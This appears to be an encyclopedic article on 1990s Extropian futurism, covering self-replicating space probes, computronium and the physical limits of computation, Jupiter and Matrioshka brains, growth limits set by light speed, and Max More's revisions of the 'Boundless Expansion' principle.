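# Cosmic expansion, computronium and selection for growth in 1990s futurism

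## The futurists of the 1990s and the idea of spreading through space

Many futurists have supposed that an advanced civilization would send craft to other stars, use the matter and energy it found there, and launch more craft from each new colony. In the 1990s a small circle of scientists, programmers and philosophers, many of them in California and the rest in touch by email, developed arguments about this idea. They asked what the colonists would build, and a common answer was computronium, matter arranged so that it computes as well as that amount of matter can. They also asked how fast a wave of colonization would travel and what sort of colonist would end up at its front. Their answers influenced two later debates, one about why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, and the other about whether any advanced intelligence would by default try to acquire everything within its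 reach.

### The Extropian circle

Most of these people met through the Extropy Institute. Tom Morrow coined the word "extropy" in January 1988 while reading about the information-based interpretation of entropy. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a post under his screen name, T0Morrow (1997) explained that he wanted a word for movement towards greater information, and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. Also in 1988, he and Max More brought out the first issue of a magazine called *Extropy*. More had grown up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied at Oxford before moving to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He became the movement's chief theorist and made "boundless expansion" one of its principles. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates the institute's founding to 1992, while Munk Debates' short biography, *Max More*,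 dates it to 1990.

*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), an information sheet for newcomers, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and "capacity for growth", among other things, and ended with "Upward and Outward!" The movement stayed small. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British *Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. The magazine reached more people, with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*.

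The mailing list, which More dates to 1991, probably mattered more than the membership or the magazine. Bostrom, who took part, remembers that the posts varied greatly in quality but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. The Extropians also held conferences, called Extro. The first took place in Sunnyvale, California, on 30 April and 1 May 1994, and Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house the night before. Cypherpunks were programmers who promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy, and the two groups overlapped. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the keynote in 1995. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* preserves the programmes, which contain strikingly little about space. The sessions are mostly about ageing, cryonics, law and online identity, and no talk between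 1994 and 2001 has interstellar travel in its title. The arguments about expansion developed mainly on the list, in the magazine and in papers that people passed around.

Six people besides More recur in those arguments. Hans Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and gave the keynote at the first Extro. His essay "Pigs in cyberspace" appeared in Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), directly after More's editorial. McClellan put Robin Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers. Hanson was a health-policy scholar at Berkeley in early 1998 and an economist at George Mason University by that summer. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Robert Bradbury gave talks on life extension and medical nanotechnology at the conferences, and designed the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers that would use the whole output of a star.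 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. Wei Dai was a list member. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names him as one of the three likely candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

Not all of these futurists were believers in a creed. Bostrom puts Hanson and Sandberg among the regulars who enjoyed the discussion and "were not necessarily joiners".

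### Four borrowed ideas

More told McClellan that Extropian ideas "don't require any new physics to work". That was roughly fair. The circle's picture of the future rested on four earlier proposals by other people, who had presented them as engineering within known physical law, though critics thought one was impossible.

The oldest of these ideas is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *More Recent Developments*, trace it to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929. The mathematician John von Neumann later gave it a theoretical basis by showing how a machine could reproduce. A machine that carries a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. In his simplest model, a grid of squares, the machine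 is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares that hold coded instructions. The box first follows the instructions to build a new box without a tail. It then copies the tail square by square, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new box, so the instructions do not have to describe the tail.

People often call such craft von Neumann probes, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied the idea to space. Freitas (1980) produced the first quantitative design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. He started from Project Daedalus, a British plan for a fusion-powered flyby of Barnard's star, and enlarged the craft so that it could brake on arrival. The probe would have a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. It would accelerate for four years to about 12% of the speed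 of light, coast for 43 years, and take about four more to slow down. It would then land a 443-tonne package on a moon of a giant planet, where the package would grow into an automatic factory and build a new probe every 500 years. Freitas calculated an element-by-element inventory of what the probe would need, but admitted that nobody had done a proper design study for a ship of that size and that its feasibility was unknown.

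In the same year the physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist. He reasoned that once a self-replicating machine reaches another solar system, its owners can use everything there and can keep the machine up to date by radioing it new designs. He argued that any species that took up interstellar communication would eventually build one, and that its probes would have filled the galaxy by now, but nobody sees them. Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed the inference. The Extropians could still adopt Tipler's economic argument that the sender pays only for the first few probes, because those build the rest from material in other solar systems.

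In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilization might surround its star with orbiting collectors and live on all of the light. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so enclosing the Sun would multiply the energy supply about two billion times and allow 31 doublings of energy use. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) cited engineering work on intercepting most of a star's light, and even on taking planets and stars apart.

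Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, changed futurists' idea of who would travel through space. In Bostrom's description, someone first scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and putting the slices under powerful microscopes. They then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, with a computational model for each type of neuron, and run the whole structure on a very powerful computer. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive this. Uploading mattered for expansion because an upload needs hardware and power but no air or farmland, and because software can be in several places at once. One of the Extropians whom McClellan met looked forward to "multiple bodies and multiple copies of myself". A population of uploads could double as fast as anyone could build computers to run it.

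The fourth idea was molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build almost anything by arranging atoms. Bostrom lists affordable space colonization among their possible uses. This is the least secure of the four ideas. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he granted that little of the nanotechnology then attracting billions of dollars resembled what Drexler had in mind. The case for expansion can be made without assemblers, though. Freitas designed his self-reproducing probe without nanotechnology, which made it heavier and slower.

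### Why light speed brings scarcity back

The Extropians' own list included the argument that space cannot support endless growth. In a November 1996 thread titled "accept no limits", one member insisted that exponential growth in a limited universe must fail in the long run, as the economist Thomas Malthus had argued about population and food. Another asked since when Malthus was a prophet of the future. In *Re: accept no limits*, Sandberg (1996) answered, "Even if Malthus was an entropic bastard, his argument is valid."

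Sandberg's argument combines two limits. Nothing can expand faster than light, which limits the volume a civilization can occupy after a given time. Physics also appears to limit how much information a bounded region can hold (the Bekenstein bound), so colonists cannot keep packing more into the same volume indefinitely. Exponential growth "of *anything*" can therefore last only for a while, though possibly a very long while, and after that growth can be no faster than the cube of time. Sandberg saw three ways around these limits: faster-than-light travel, an empire linked by wormholes, or a way past the Bekenstein bound. He knew of no evidence that any of them was possible, and thought wormholes were perhaps the least unlikely.

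The arithmetic shows how soon the trouble arrives. A sphere that grows at the speed of light has a radius of t light-years after t years, and so a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years. Take 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, roughly the density near the Sun. The number of stars in reach is then

0.004 × (4/3)πt³ ≈ 0.0168t³.

Now start with a population that fills one star system and doubles every century. After t years it needs 2^(t/100) star systems.

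| Years | Stars in reach | Star systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,800 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 million | 1,024 |
| 2,000 | 134 million | 1.05 million |
| 2,800 | 368 million | 268 million |
| 2,900 | 409 million | 537 million |
| 4,000 | 1.07 billion | 1.1 trillion |

For the first two thousand years, the population has far more room than it needs. It then catches up within a few centuries, and by about year 2,900 it has outgrown all the stars it could have reached. By about year 4,000 it would need a thousand times as many stars as it has.

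Changing the assumptions mainly changes the date of the crossing. If every star could support a million times as many people, it would come after about 5,100 years. If the ships travelled at only a tenth of the speed of light, it would come after about 1,600. The galaxy's thin disc shape also makes the crossing earlier. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the ships reach new stars only around the rim, so the number of stars reached grows with the square of time instead of the cube. For a disc 1,000 light-years thick, the crossing comes after about 2,640 years.

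If a quantity rises as t³, its annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000, and continues to fall. Doubling every century requires growth of about 0.7% a year. Any fixed growth rate, however small, eventually exceeds 3/t.

Self-replicating machines face the same limit. If Freitas's probes doubled every 500 years, forty doublings would produce a trillion of them in 20,000 years. In that time, a craft moving at 12% of light speed could travel at most 2,400 light-years, and a sphere of that radius holds around 230 million stars. Freitas and Merkle call such growth mobility-limited, meaning that the machines could build copies faster than they could carry them to new sites. Over billions of years, growth would be slower than cubic. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, derives cubic growth for a static universe, but real space expands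 as the colonists cross it, so a front moving at constant speed reaches new galaxies more slowly.

The calculation does not prove that a population will keep doubling until it hits the limit. People, or whatever succeeds them, might stop having children or copying themselves long before. It shows that growth cannot continue at a steady rate forever, and that it can continue longest at the edge of the settled region. Freitas and Merkle describe a colony of replicators spreading over a flat surface, where those in the middle are soon surrounded and must stop reproducing while those at the boundary can continue. Likewise, in space, only the outermost colonists have empty stars ahead of them.

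### Selection effects

So it matters who those outermost colonists are. The circle reasoned about them using selection effects, which requires no knowledge of alien or posthuman psychology. A selection effect is a pattern that arises because only those who behave in a certain way remain in the place observed, whatever most actors wanted. For example, the people still at a party at three in the morning are those who like to stay up late, even if the host invited mostly early risers, because the early risers have gone home.

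By the same logic, an observer at the edge of a wave of colonization would meet colonists who had kept moving, even if most colonists preferred to settle down. The party example depends on guests having different bedtimes, and the frontier argument likewise requires colonists who differ from one another, or whose descendants come to differ. Michael Arbib, a computer scientist who proposed self-reproducing interstellar machines in 1974, had already raised this possibility, asking "What if they start to mutate?" in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A remark by Carl Feynman about selection at the frontier prompted Hanson to build a formal model, which he announced on the Extropians' list in March 1998. He thanked Bostrom, Dai, Sandberg and Tipler, among others, for comments.

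Discussions of cosmic expansion easily confuse three claims that need quite different support. The first is that expansion is good. This is a value judgement, and someone could accept it while expecting that expansion will never happen. The second is a prediction that competition will select for expansion, which could come true even if nearly everyone involved thought expansion was a mistake. The third is that almost any goal gives an agent an instrumental reason to expand, because more matter and energy would probably help achieve it. If this is right, it applies even to a single mind with no rivals.

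## Computronium: matter as raw material for thought

People who expected uploads and artificial minds to inherit the future valued an asteroid or a star largely by how much computing it could provide. They used the word "computronium" for matter that provided as much computing as matter can. They took the word from physics, where it had a somewhat different meaning.

### From programmable matter to the mailing list

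Between 1987 and 1993 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a computer called CAM-8. In his curriculum vitae, Toffoli (2021) lists it as a machine that "embodies the concept of programmable matter". CAM-8 ran cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a few bits and repeatedly update by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell's neighbourhood. Because no cell needs a connection to a distant one, a builder can extend the grid indefinitely by adding more cells. If the cells shrank to the size of molecules, the grid would become programmable matter, a uniform block that could simulate a fluid, a magnet or another computer, depending on the program. The journal *Science* reported on the idea in August 1991, and the word "computronium" dates from then at the latest.

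Margolus gave the physical reasoning in *Crystalline Computation*, a 1998 book chapter. At the smallest scales, physical law is local. It is also invertible, which means that the present state of an isolated system fixes its past as well as its future. Margolus argued that hardware with the same two properties could in principle compute faster and more densely than any other kind. One of his examples of an invertible computer is a checkerboard with a 0 or a 1 on every square. All the black squares update together, and each one flips if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. Then the white squares do the same. The neighbours of a black square are all white, so they stay fixed while it updates, and applying the rule to the black squares a second time restores the earlier pattern. The machine therefore never loses information and can run backwards.

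The word "computronium" had reached the Extropians' list by November 1998, when a member asked Eugene Leitl, a frequent poster, whether he had coined it. Leitl (1998) replied with a passage from Margolus's chapter, in which Margolus predicts that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future will be crystals of identical invertible elements. He adds that a small chunk of "this computronium" would outperform all the computers in the world at the time he was writing.

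Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, looked through his notes and credited Robert Freitas, the designer of the self-reproducing probe, with inventing the term on 18 May 1999. He asked whether anyone on the list knew of an older use. Leitl's post predates that by six months and the *Science* report by nearly eight years, so Freitas cannot have coined it.

By "computronium", Margolus meant a general-purpose material. When a problem is irregular, he wrote, "we will put the irregularities into the program, not the hardware". The Extropians later used the word for the best possible computer, whatever its design. Bradbury quotes a glossary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a list member who later became a well-known writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. It defines computronium as matter transformed into "an optimized, maximally efficient computer". Yudkowsky thought a typical example would be a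 grid that gave every atom a computational role. He also listed stranger candidates, such as neutronium, and Bradbury teased him that these had "not-so-insignificant issues of lifetime and I/O" to resolve first.

Bradbury's own version was almost the reverse of Margolus's. He expected computronium to be special-purpose and constantly rebuilt, because someone with a hard problem might finish sooner by first designing and building the ideal hardware for it than by starting at once on whatever general-purpose hardware was available. But the best design may need a rare element, and turning the gadolinium from one machine into sodium coolant for the next takes time and energy. If these obstacles are large enough, a general-purpose design is better. Bradbury doubted that anyone could settle the question without a theory of what advanced intelligences want to think about.

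The physicist Suzanne Gildert used a similar point in 2011 to reject the concept. In a passage reprinted by the blog Futurismic, she argued that the most efficient arrangement of matter varies so much from task to task that no single arrangement can be called computronium. A reader objected that she had the definition wrong, and that computronium is the densest computing system anyone can build out of matter. That correction is fair, but part of her point still holds. The design that stores the most bits per kilogram need not be the one that runs fastest or uses the least energy, so the best design depends on which of these criteria is chosen.

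### The physical limits

Physics supplies a separate limit for each of these measures. The one on energy comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasure leaves it with one. The lost entropy has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. The least possible amount is

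E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8×10²⁶ watts. If a civilization caught all of it and used it at 300 K, it could erase

3.8×10²⁶ ÷ 2.9×10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3×10⁴⁷ bits a second.

(No engine can turn all the sunlight into useful work, but at this temperature an ideal one would lose only about 5%.) Bostrom has estimated that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. If each operation erased one bit, the Sun could supply enough energy to repeat them all in less than a hundred-billionth of a second.

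However, Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasure. The astronomer Brian Lacki notes in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) that any computation can run in a reversible form that need not require any work, a result Charles Bennett published in 1973. Margolus's crystal was invertible partly for this reason. So 1.3×10⁴⁷ is an upper limit for computers that erase information at 300 K, and a civilization with good reversible hardware could compute more with the same sunlight.

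The limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, which Sandberg had cited against endless growth. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein told the magazine Plus that he meant information as "something that you can store and reproduce", which always needs a physical carrier. The bound exists because a region of a given size and energy has only so many distinguishable states. A set of course notes called *Matrioshka Brains* puts the bound in convenient units, which work out as

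I ≤ 2.58×10⁴³ × M × R bits

for an object with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre could hold at most 1.6×10⁴² bits. Nothing resembling ordinary matter comes close to that. The same notes give Sandberg's estimate for diamond-like material, about 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, with far higher figures for the crushed matter inside white dwarfs and neutron stars.

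Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system's average energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through each second. Adding one joule to a computer can speed it up by at most about 3×10³³ operations a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory by imagining a laptop of one kilogram and one litre that devotes all of its energy to computing, including the energy in its mass. It would perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. (That is twice what the figure of 3×10³³ per joule implies, because Lloyd counted the fastest possible single step, not the average over a long run.) Its temperature would be about a billion degrees, and Lloyd remarked that it would look like "a small piece of the Big Bang". If it were compressed into a black hole, it would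 run at the same total speed but hold only 3.8×10¹⁶ bits, which is exactly Bekenstein's maximum for something so small.

Borsten and Kim (2026) examine schemes for getting round limits like these, for instance by exploiting the way gravity makes clocks run at different rates. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, they argue that fundamental physics restricts these schemes too.

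All these figures are upper limits, and they don't guarantee that anyone could build a machine that comes within a factor of a billion of them.

### Moravec's cities

Moravec (1992) made the best-known attempt to calculate a population from such limits, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He began with Bekenstein's bound, which he took to allow about a megabyte in a hydrogen atom. The formula above gives roughly two million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte, so he had the right order of magnitude. He then set that figure aside as too exotic and assumed that storing one bit would take 100 atoms. This was sensible, since Sandberg's later estimate for diamond-like material works out at a little under 200 atoms per bit.

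The rest is multiplication and division. The copy of the essay on Carnegie Mellon's website has lost its superscripts, so that 10⁵⁶ appears as "1056". With the exponents restored, the steps are these:

| Quantity | Moravec's figure |
|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ |
| Bits they could store, at 100 atoms a bit | 10⁵⁴ |
| Bits to encode a human brain | 10¹⁵ |
| Bits for a person with a simulated body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ |
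| Bits for a city of a million people | 10²⁴ |
| Cities the solar system could store | 10³⁰ |

Moravec pointed out that 10³⁰ is far more than the number of stars in the visible universe, which he put at 10²². He then multiplied 10³⁰ by 10¹¹ stars per galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies and got 10⁵¹ cities, though the correct product is 10⁵².

Moravec's atom count is also off by a factor of ten. The Sun, which has more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, weighs 2×10³⁰ kilograms. It is mostly hydrogen with some helium, so its average atom weighs about 2.1×10⁻²⁷ kilograms. Dividing the Sun's mass by this figure gives roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, and therefore 10³¹ cities. The correction hardly matters to the argument, because Earth alone has about 1.3×10⁵⁰ atoms, enough on his assumptions for 10²⁴ cities, still a hundred times his number of stars.

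A more serious problem is that Moravec counted storage but not power. His 10³⁰ cities have 10³⁶ inhabitants. If they shared the Sun's output at 300 K, each could erase about 1.3×10¹¹ bits a second. Moravec later estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁴ computer instructions a second. Even if every instruction erased only one bit, the Sun could run only about one in 800 of the stored inhabitants at any moment. Reversible computing would ease the shortage. But nearly all the atoms in the calculation are in the Sun, and a civilization that took the Sun apart for storage would lose it as a source of power. On these figures, energy runs short long before matter does, so the design of a very large computer has to account for power and heat.

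### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

The first very large computer the list discussed was the Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer or mind the size of a large planet. In an August 1999 post, Sandberg traced the phrase to Keith Henson, who had proposed turning the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg thought the novelist Olaf Stapledon had been the first to imagine a mind as big as a planet.

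The most careful work on the subject is Sandberg (1999), *The physics of information processing superobjects*. Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, announced it as a study of how physics limits the density, speed, size, heat and communications of such objects. An appendix contains a worked design called Zeus. According to the summary in *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of Earth. Jupiter, by comparison, has 318 times the mass of Earth. Fusion reactors power Zeus from outside a protective shield, which also carries the radiators. In the layout that Sandberg preferred, the computing and memory occupy a skin little more than a kilometre thick, and optical connections fill nearly all the rest.

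Heat is the main obstacle to anything larger or busier. Sandberg worked through the problem in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface. If each cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface is at temperature T, the two balance when

(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴, so R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10⁻⁸. Ordinary matter melts above about 3,600 K, and that fixes the greatest possible radius. A solid ball of material as power-hungry as a modern processor chip, at 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could be only 29 centimetres in radius. At the power density of a human brain the limit is 2 kilometres. A ball the size of a planet could afford only a few watts per cubic metre. Pumping coolant through the interior helps, but the pipes take up room, and the larger the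 ball, the more of it has to be pipes.

Slowing everything down helps much more. In the reversible circuits that Sandberg considered, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat by a factor of a thousand, so the ball can be a thousand times wider and have a billion times the volume. It does some 30 million times as much computing in total as the small fast ball, although only 3% as much per kilogram. Someone short of matter would build the fast ball, while someone with plenty of matter and a heat problem would build the slow one, and both could call the result computronium. Sandberg concluded that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and asteroid-sized ones far easier. In May 1999 he had already told the list that anyone was unlikely to want the large kind without a strong need for very fast and dense communication.

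Two months later, Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, declared the Jupiter brain obsolete. One of his reasons was that an object the size of Jupiter could not use the whole output of a star without melting. He was right by a wide margin, since a Jupiter-sized ball that absorbed and re-radiated all the Sun's light would settle at around 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's surface. His other reason was that a solid object of that size would use most of its energy to pump coolant through itself against friction.

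Bradbury's Matrioshka brain avoids both problems because its shells spread the computers out around the star. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight, and each shell's waste heat powers the next, cooler shell outside it. Each is built from the kind of computronium that works best at its temperature, which Bradbury later said would range from roughly 3,000 K down to 10 K. He estimated that a single shell might use about 30% of the star's power and a nest of them 80 to 90%. He also estimated that the whole structure would have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the human population. He granted that a Jupiter brain might still be faster on a limited set of problems, because its parts are closer together.

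Bradbury's case against the planet-sized ball has held up better than his case for nesting. The astronomer Jason Wright found in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) that nested shells bring little or no advantage for computation at Landauer's limit. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an ideal shell receives power L from a star at temperature T₁ and gives off its waste heat at T₂. It can do L(1 − T₂/T₁) of work, and each erasure costs kT₂ ln 2, so the number of erasures per second is

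(L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

All that energy ends up as heat and flows outward, so a second shell at T₃ receives the same power L and adds (L / k ln 2) × (1/T₃ − 1/T₂). The two 1/T₂ terms cancel, so the total is the same as for a single shell at T₃, and the inner shell adds nothing. Nesting could still help if real shells fell well short of the ideal, as they might given Bradbury's 30% figure, and Wright treats imperfect efficiency as one of the complications to his result.

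Large cold shells also use material inefficiently. Cooling a single shell from 300 K to 30 K cuts the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of ten. But a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the shell needs ten thousand times the area. Its radius would grow from 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun to 170 times, well beyond Neptune. Wright had suggested in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that spheres for computing might be larger and cooler than other kinds, though with strongly diminishing returns. By 2023 he had concluded that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. A civilization that built one would have no use for most of the matter in its planetary system as computing machinery for its own star.

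### Whether unused matter is wasted

The Extropians often wrote as if matter were wasted until someone turned it into a computer. Moravec complained that "only an infinitesimal fraction of existing matter and space is doing interesting work", and looked forward to a time when every bit would belong to a relevant computation or store a useful datum. Yudkowsky joked in his glossary that a true Extropian would regard computronium as matter's natural state.

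Physics alone cannot support this, because in one sense there is no idle matter. Lloyd wrote in *Computational capacity of the universe*, "Merely by existing, all physical systems register information," and they process it whenever their particles interact. In this sense, a lump of granite computes its own behaviour. Gildert made the same observation in her attack on computronium, adding that people want matter to compute "the things that WE care about". Moravec's sentence depends on the word "interesting" in the same way. Someone who calls an asteroid idle is saying that nothing it does interests them.

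The claim that an asteroid is going to waste because it could run a city of minds assumes that the city would be better than the asteroid as it is, by enough to justify the work of conversion. Many people would accept that for one asteroid and one city. But the Extropians wanted to draw the same conclusion about all the matter within reach, which requires the assumption to remain true after the first 10²⁹ cities. Some utilitarians can accept this because they think every additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount. For someone who wants knowledge, great art, or a good life for the people who already exist, another city would probably add very little after some point. A person who values Saturn's rings for their own sake would count their conversion as a loss from the start.

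The premise also has to be about particular computations. A planet of perfect computronium that only printed the digits of pi would meet every definition in this section, but hardly anyone would think it better than an ordinary planet. Moravec expected the inhabitants of his cyberspace to be mostly "very unhuman disembodied superminds" that support themselves in a market for memory and processing time. Counting bits would not show whether their existence was good for them or for anyone else.

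Even if one accepts the premise, the charge of waste fits energy better than matter. Sunlight that escapes into space is gone for practical purposes, whereas an asteroid left alone will still be there in a million years, so a civilization can still use it later. The argument for haste therefore depends on the loss of starlight, or on the risk that rivals will take the asteroid first.

Hans Moravec thought that as undeveloped territory ran out, competitive success would depend on "using already available matter and space in ever more refined and useful forms". He expected this competition to turn matter into machinery whether or not anyone judged the result to be good. Max More and other Extropians also said that such growth was desirable.

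## Boundless expansion as an Extropian principle

Max More set out the movement's values in the Extropian Principles, a document he revised for more than a decade. In the mid-1990s there were five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Members remembered them by their initials, BEST DO IT SO. Most of what More wrote under the first principle was not about conquering the galaxy, though outsiders could easily take "Boundless Expansion" for a plan to do so.

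### What "expansion" covered

More's definition of boundless expansion was already mostly about people in *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992), issued in August 1992. He had changed some of the wording by the version dated January 1996, which he posted to the list as *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996). *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) renamed the principle, and *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) softened the text again. The short definitions compare as follows.

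| | 2.01 (1992) | 2.6 (1996) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Seek more | intelligence, wisdom, personal power | intelligence, wisdom, effectiveness | as in 1996 | as in 1996 |
| Lifespan | unlimited | unlimited | indefinite | open-ended |
| Limits to remove | natural, social, biological, psychological | political, cultural, biological, psychological | as in 1996 | as in 1996 |
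| Closing words | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | as in 1996 | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

The definition of boundless expansion mentions space briefly at the end until 1998, and not at all in 2003. The rest describes how a person might live longer, become more intelligent, and be freer of governments, customs and inherited biology. No version mentions taking planets apart or claiming matter before someone else does.

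Two of the eighteen sentences in the 1996 text's longer explanation of the principle are about space. In the first, More predicts "a graduation from Earth" and the settlement of the cosmos. In the second, he writes that migration into space will "immensely enlarge" the energy and resources available to civilization. The second is the closest he came to recommending the acquisition of resources, and he used it to answer environmentalists who expected shortages.

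A hostile reader could still find some support in the 1992 definition, which includes "personal power", and in the 1996 explanation, which ends with a wish to "master reality up to and beyond any currently foreseeable limits". Max More removed both phrases. In 1998 he also rewrote the definition of extropy so that it ended with "capacity for improvement" instead of "growth".

### Why More changed the name

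In a post to the list on 9 June 2000, More (2000) explained that a number of people had disliked "Boundless Expansion" because it gave the impression that Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". He had some regrets, because he thought "expansion" suggested many different paths better than "progress" did, and he asked for a word that would do this without the "perhaps imperialist" overtones. That October, he added that the old name had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake".

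More had other reasons for replacing "boundless expansion". He was already looking for an alternative in August 1996, less than a month after he posted version 2.6. He favoured "limitless improvement", partly because people kept confusing the principle with a "boundless optimism" that he had never proposed. When he announced a first draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he wrote that he wanted a slightly more sober style. In the finished version he also changed "market-mediated" environmentalism to "non-coercive" in the longer explanation, but he kept the sentence about expanding into the universe word for word. That sentence stayed in the short definition until 2003, and even then the longer text described life as likely to "inhabit the cosmos".

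Several members wanted the old name back. Elaine Walker, whose life focused on getting into space, had been reciting the principles for years. In *v2.5 vs v3.0* (Walker 2000), she set the two versions side by side and called the change depressing. Sandberg also preferred "Boundless Expansion". He agreed that people too readily attributed the paving idea to Extropians, but saw no reason to give up a good term for that reason.

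Another member, Mike Lorrey, linked the impression to Robert Bradbury's plans for dismantling solar systems, which he called "probably the epitome" of paving over the universe. He compared the attitude to that of the Vogons, the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who demolish Earth to make way for a bypass. Lorrey liked many of Bradbury's ideas and mostly blamed other people's "ecological mindsets", but he thought a universe of gardens and parks better expressed what Extropians hoped for.

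The members disagreed about what to do with planets. In a thread about Mars, one of them told Sandberg that the planet was on the "to-do" list for dismantlement because usefulness for computing trumped beauty. Sandberg, who was making pictures of Martian landscapes at the time, replied with an invented treaty, the Cruithne Accords of 2136, which ended a fictional conflict between terraformers and "Dysonistas" over the solar system's mass and energy. Fears for the planets therefore had a real basis in Bradbury's designs for turning them into computronium. More's principle was equally compatible with those designs and with leaving Mars alone.

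### Abundance, markets and consent

More's confidence about growth rested partly on economics. "Resource limits are not immutable," he wrote in 1996, and he attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe". The *Ottawa Citizen* (1995) described the Extropians as people who wanted to forget "eco-panic" and limits to growth. Their main authority was the economist Julian Simon, whose book *The Ultimate Resource* was among the first ten titles on More's reading list. Simon argued that when a material runs short its price rises, which gives users a reason to economize, miners a reason to look for more, and inventors a reason to find a substitute that does the same job, as glass fibre often can for copper wire.

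This argument is good for copper but much weaker for matter and energy in general, because every substitute is made of matter and takes energy to produce. Sandberg had pointed out on the list that the speed of light eventually limits growth to the cube of time, and no price can change that. More's fuller statements were more careful than his slogans. He wrote that space would enlarge resources immensely, and in 1998 that he saw "no shortage of resources to allow growth", which may well be true for the next thousand years. "Advancing without end" contradicts Sandberg's limit only if it means steady percentage growth in something physical. A civilization could keep learning for an extremely long time with a fixed supply of matter.

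More also trusted spontaneous order, the order that arises from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. Markets were his chief example. He believed that prices carry more information than any person or organization could gather, so he had "no use" for central control by experts. In October 1998 he replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with Open Society, which included a preference for "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion". He still firmly favoured markets, but in a reply to a list member that September he had listed questions he regarded as open, such as which liability rules work best and how to make people bear the costs they impose on others.

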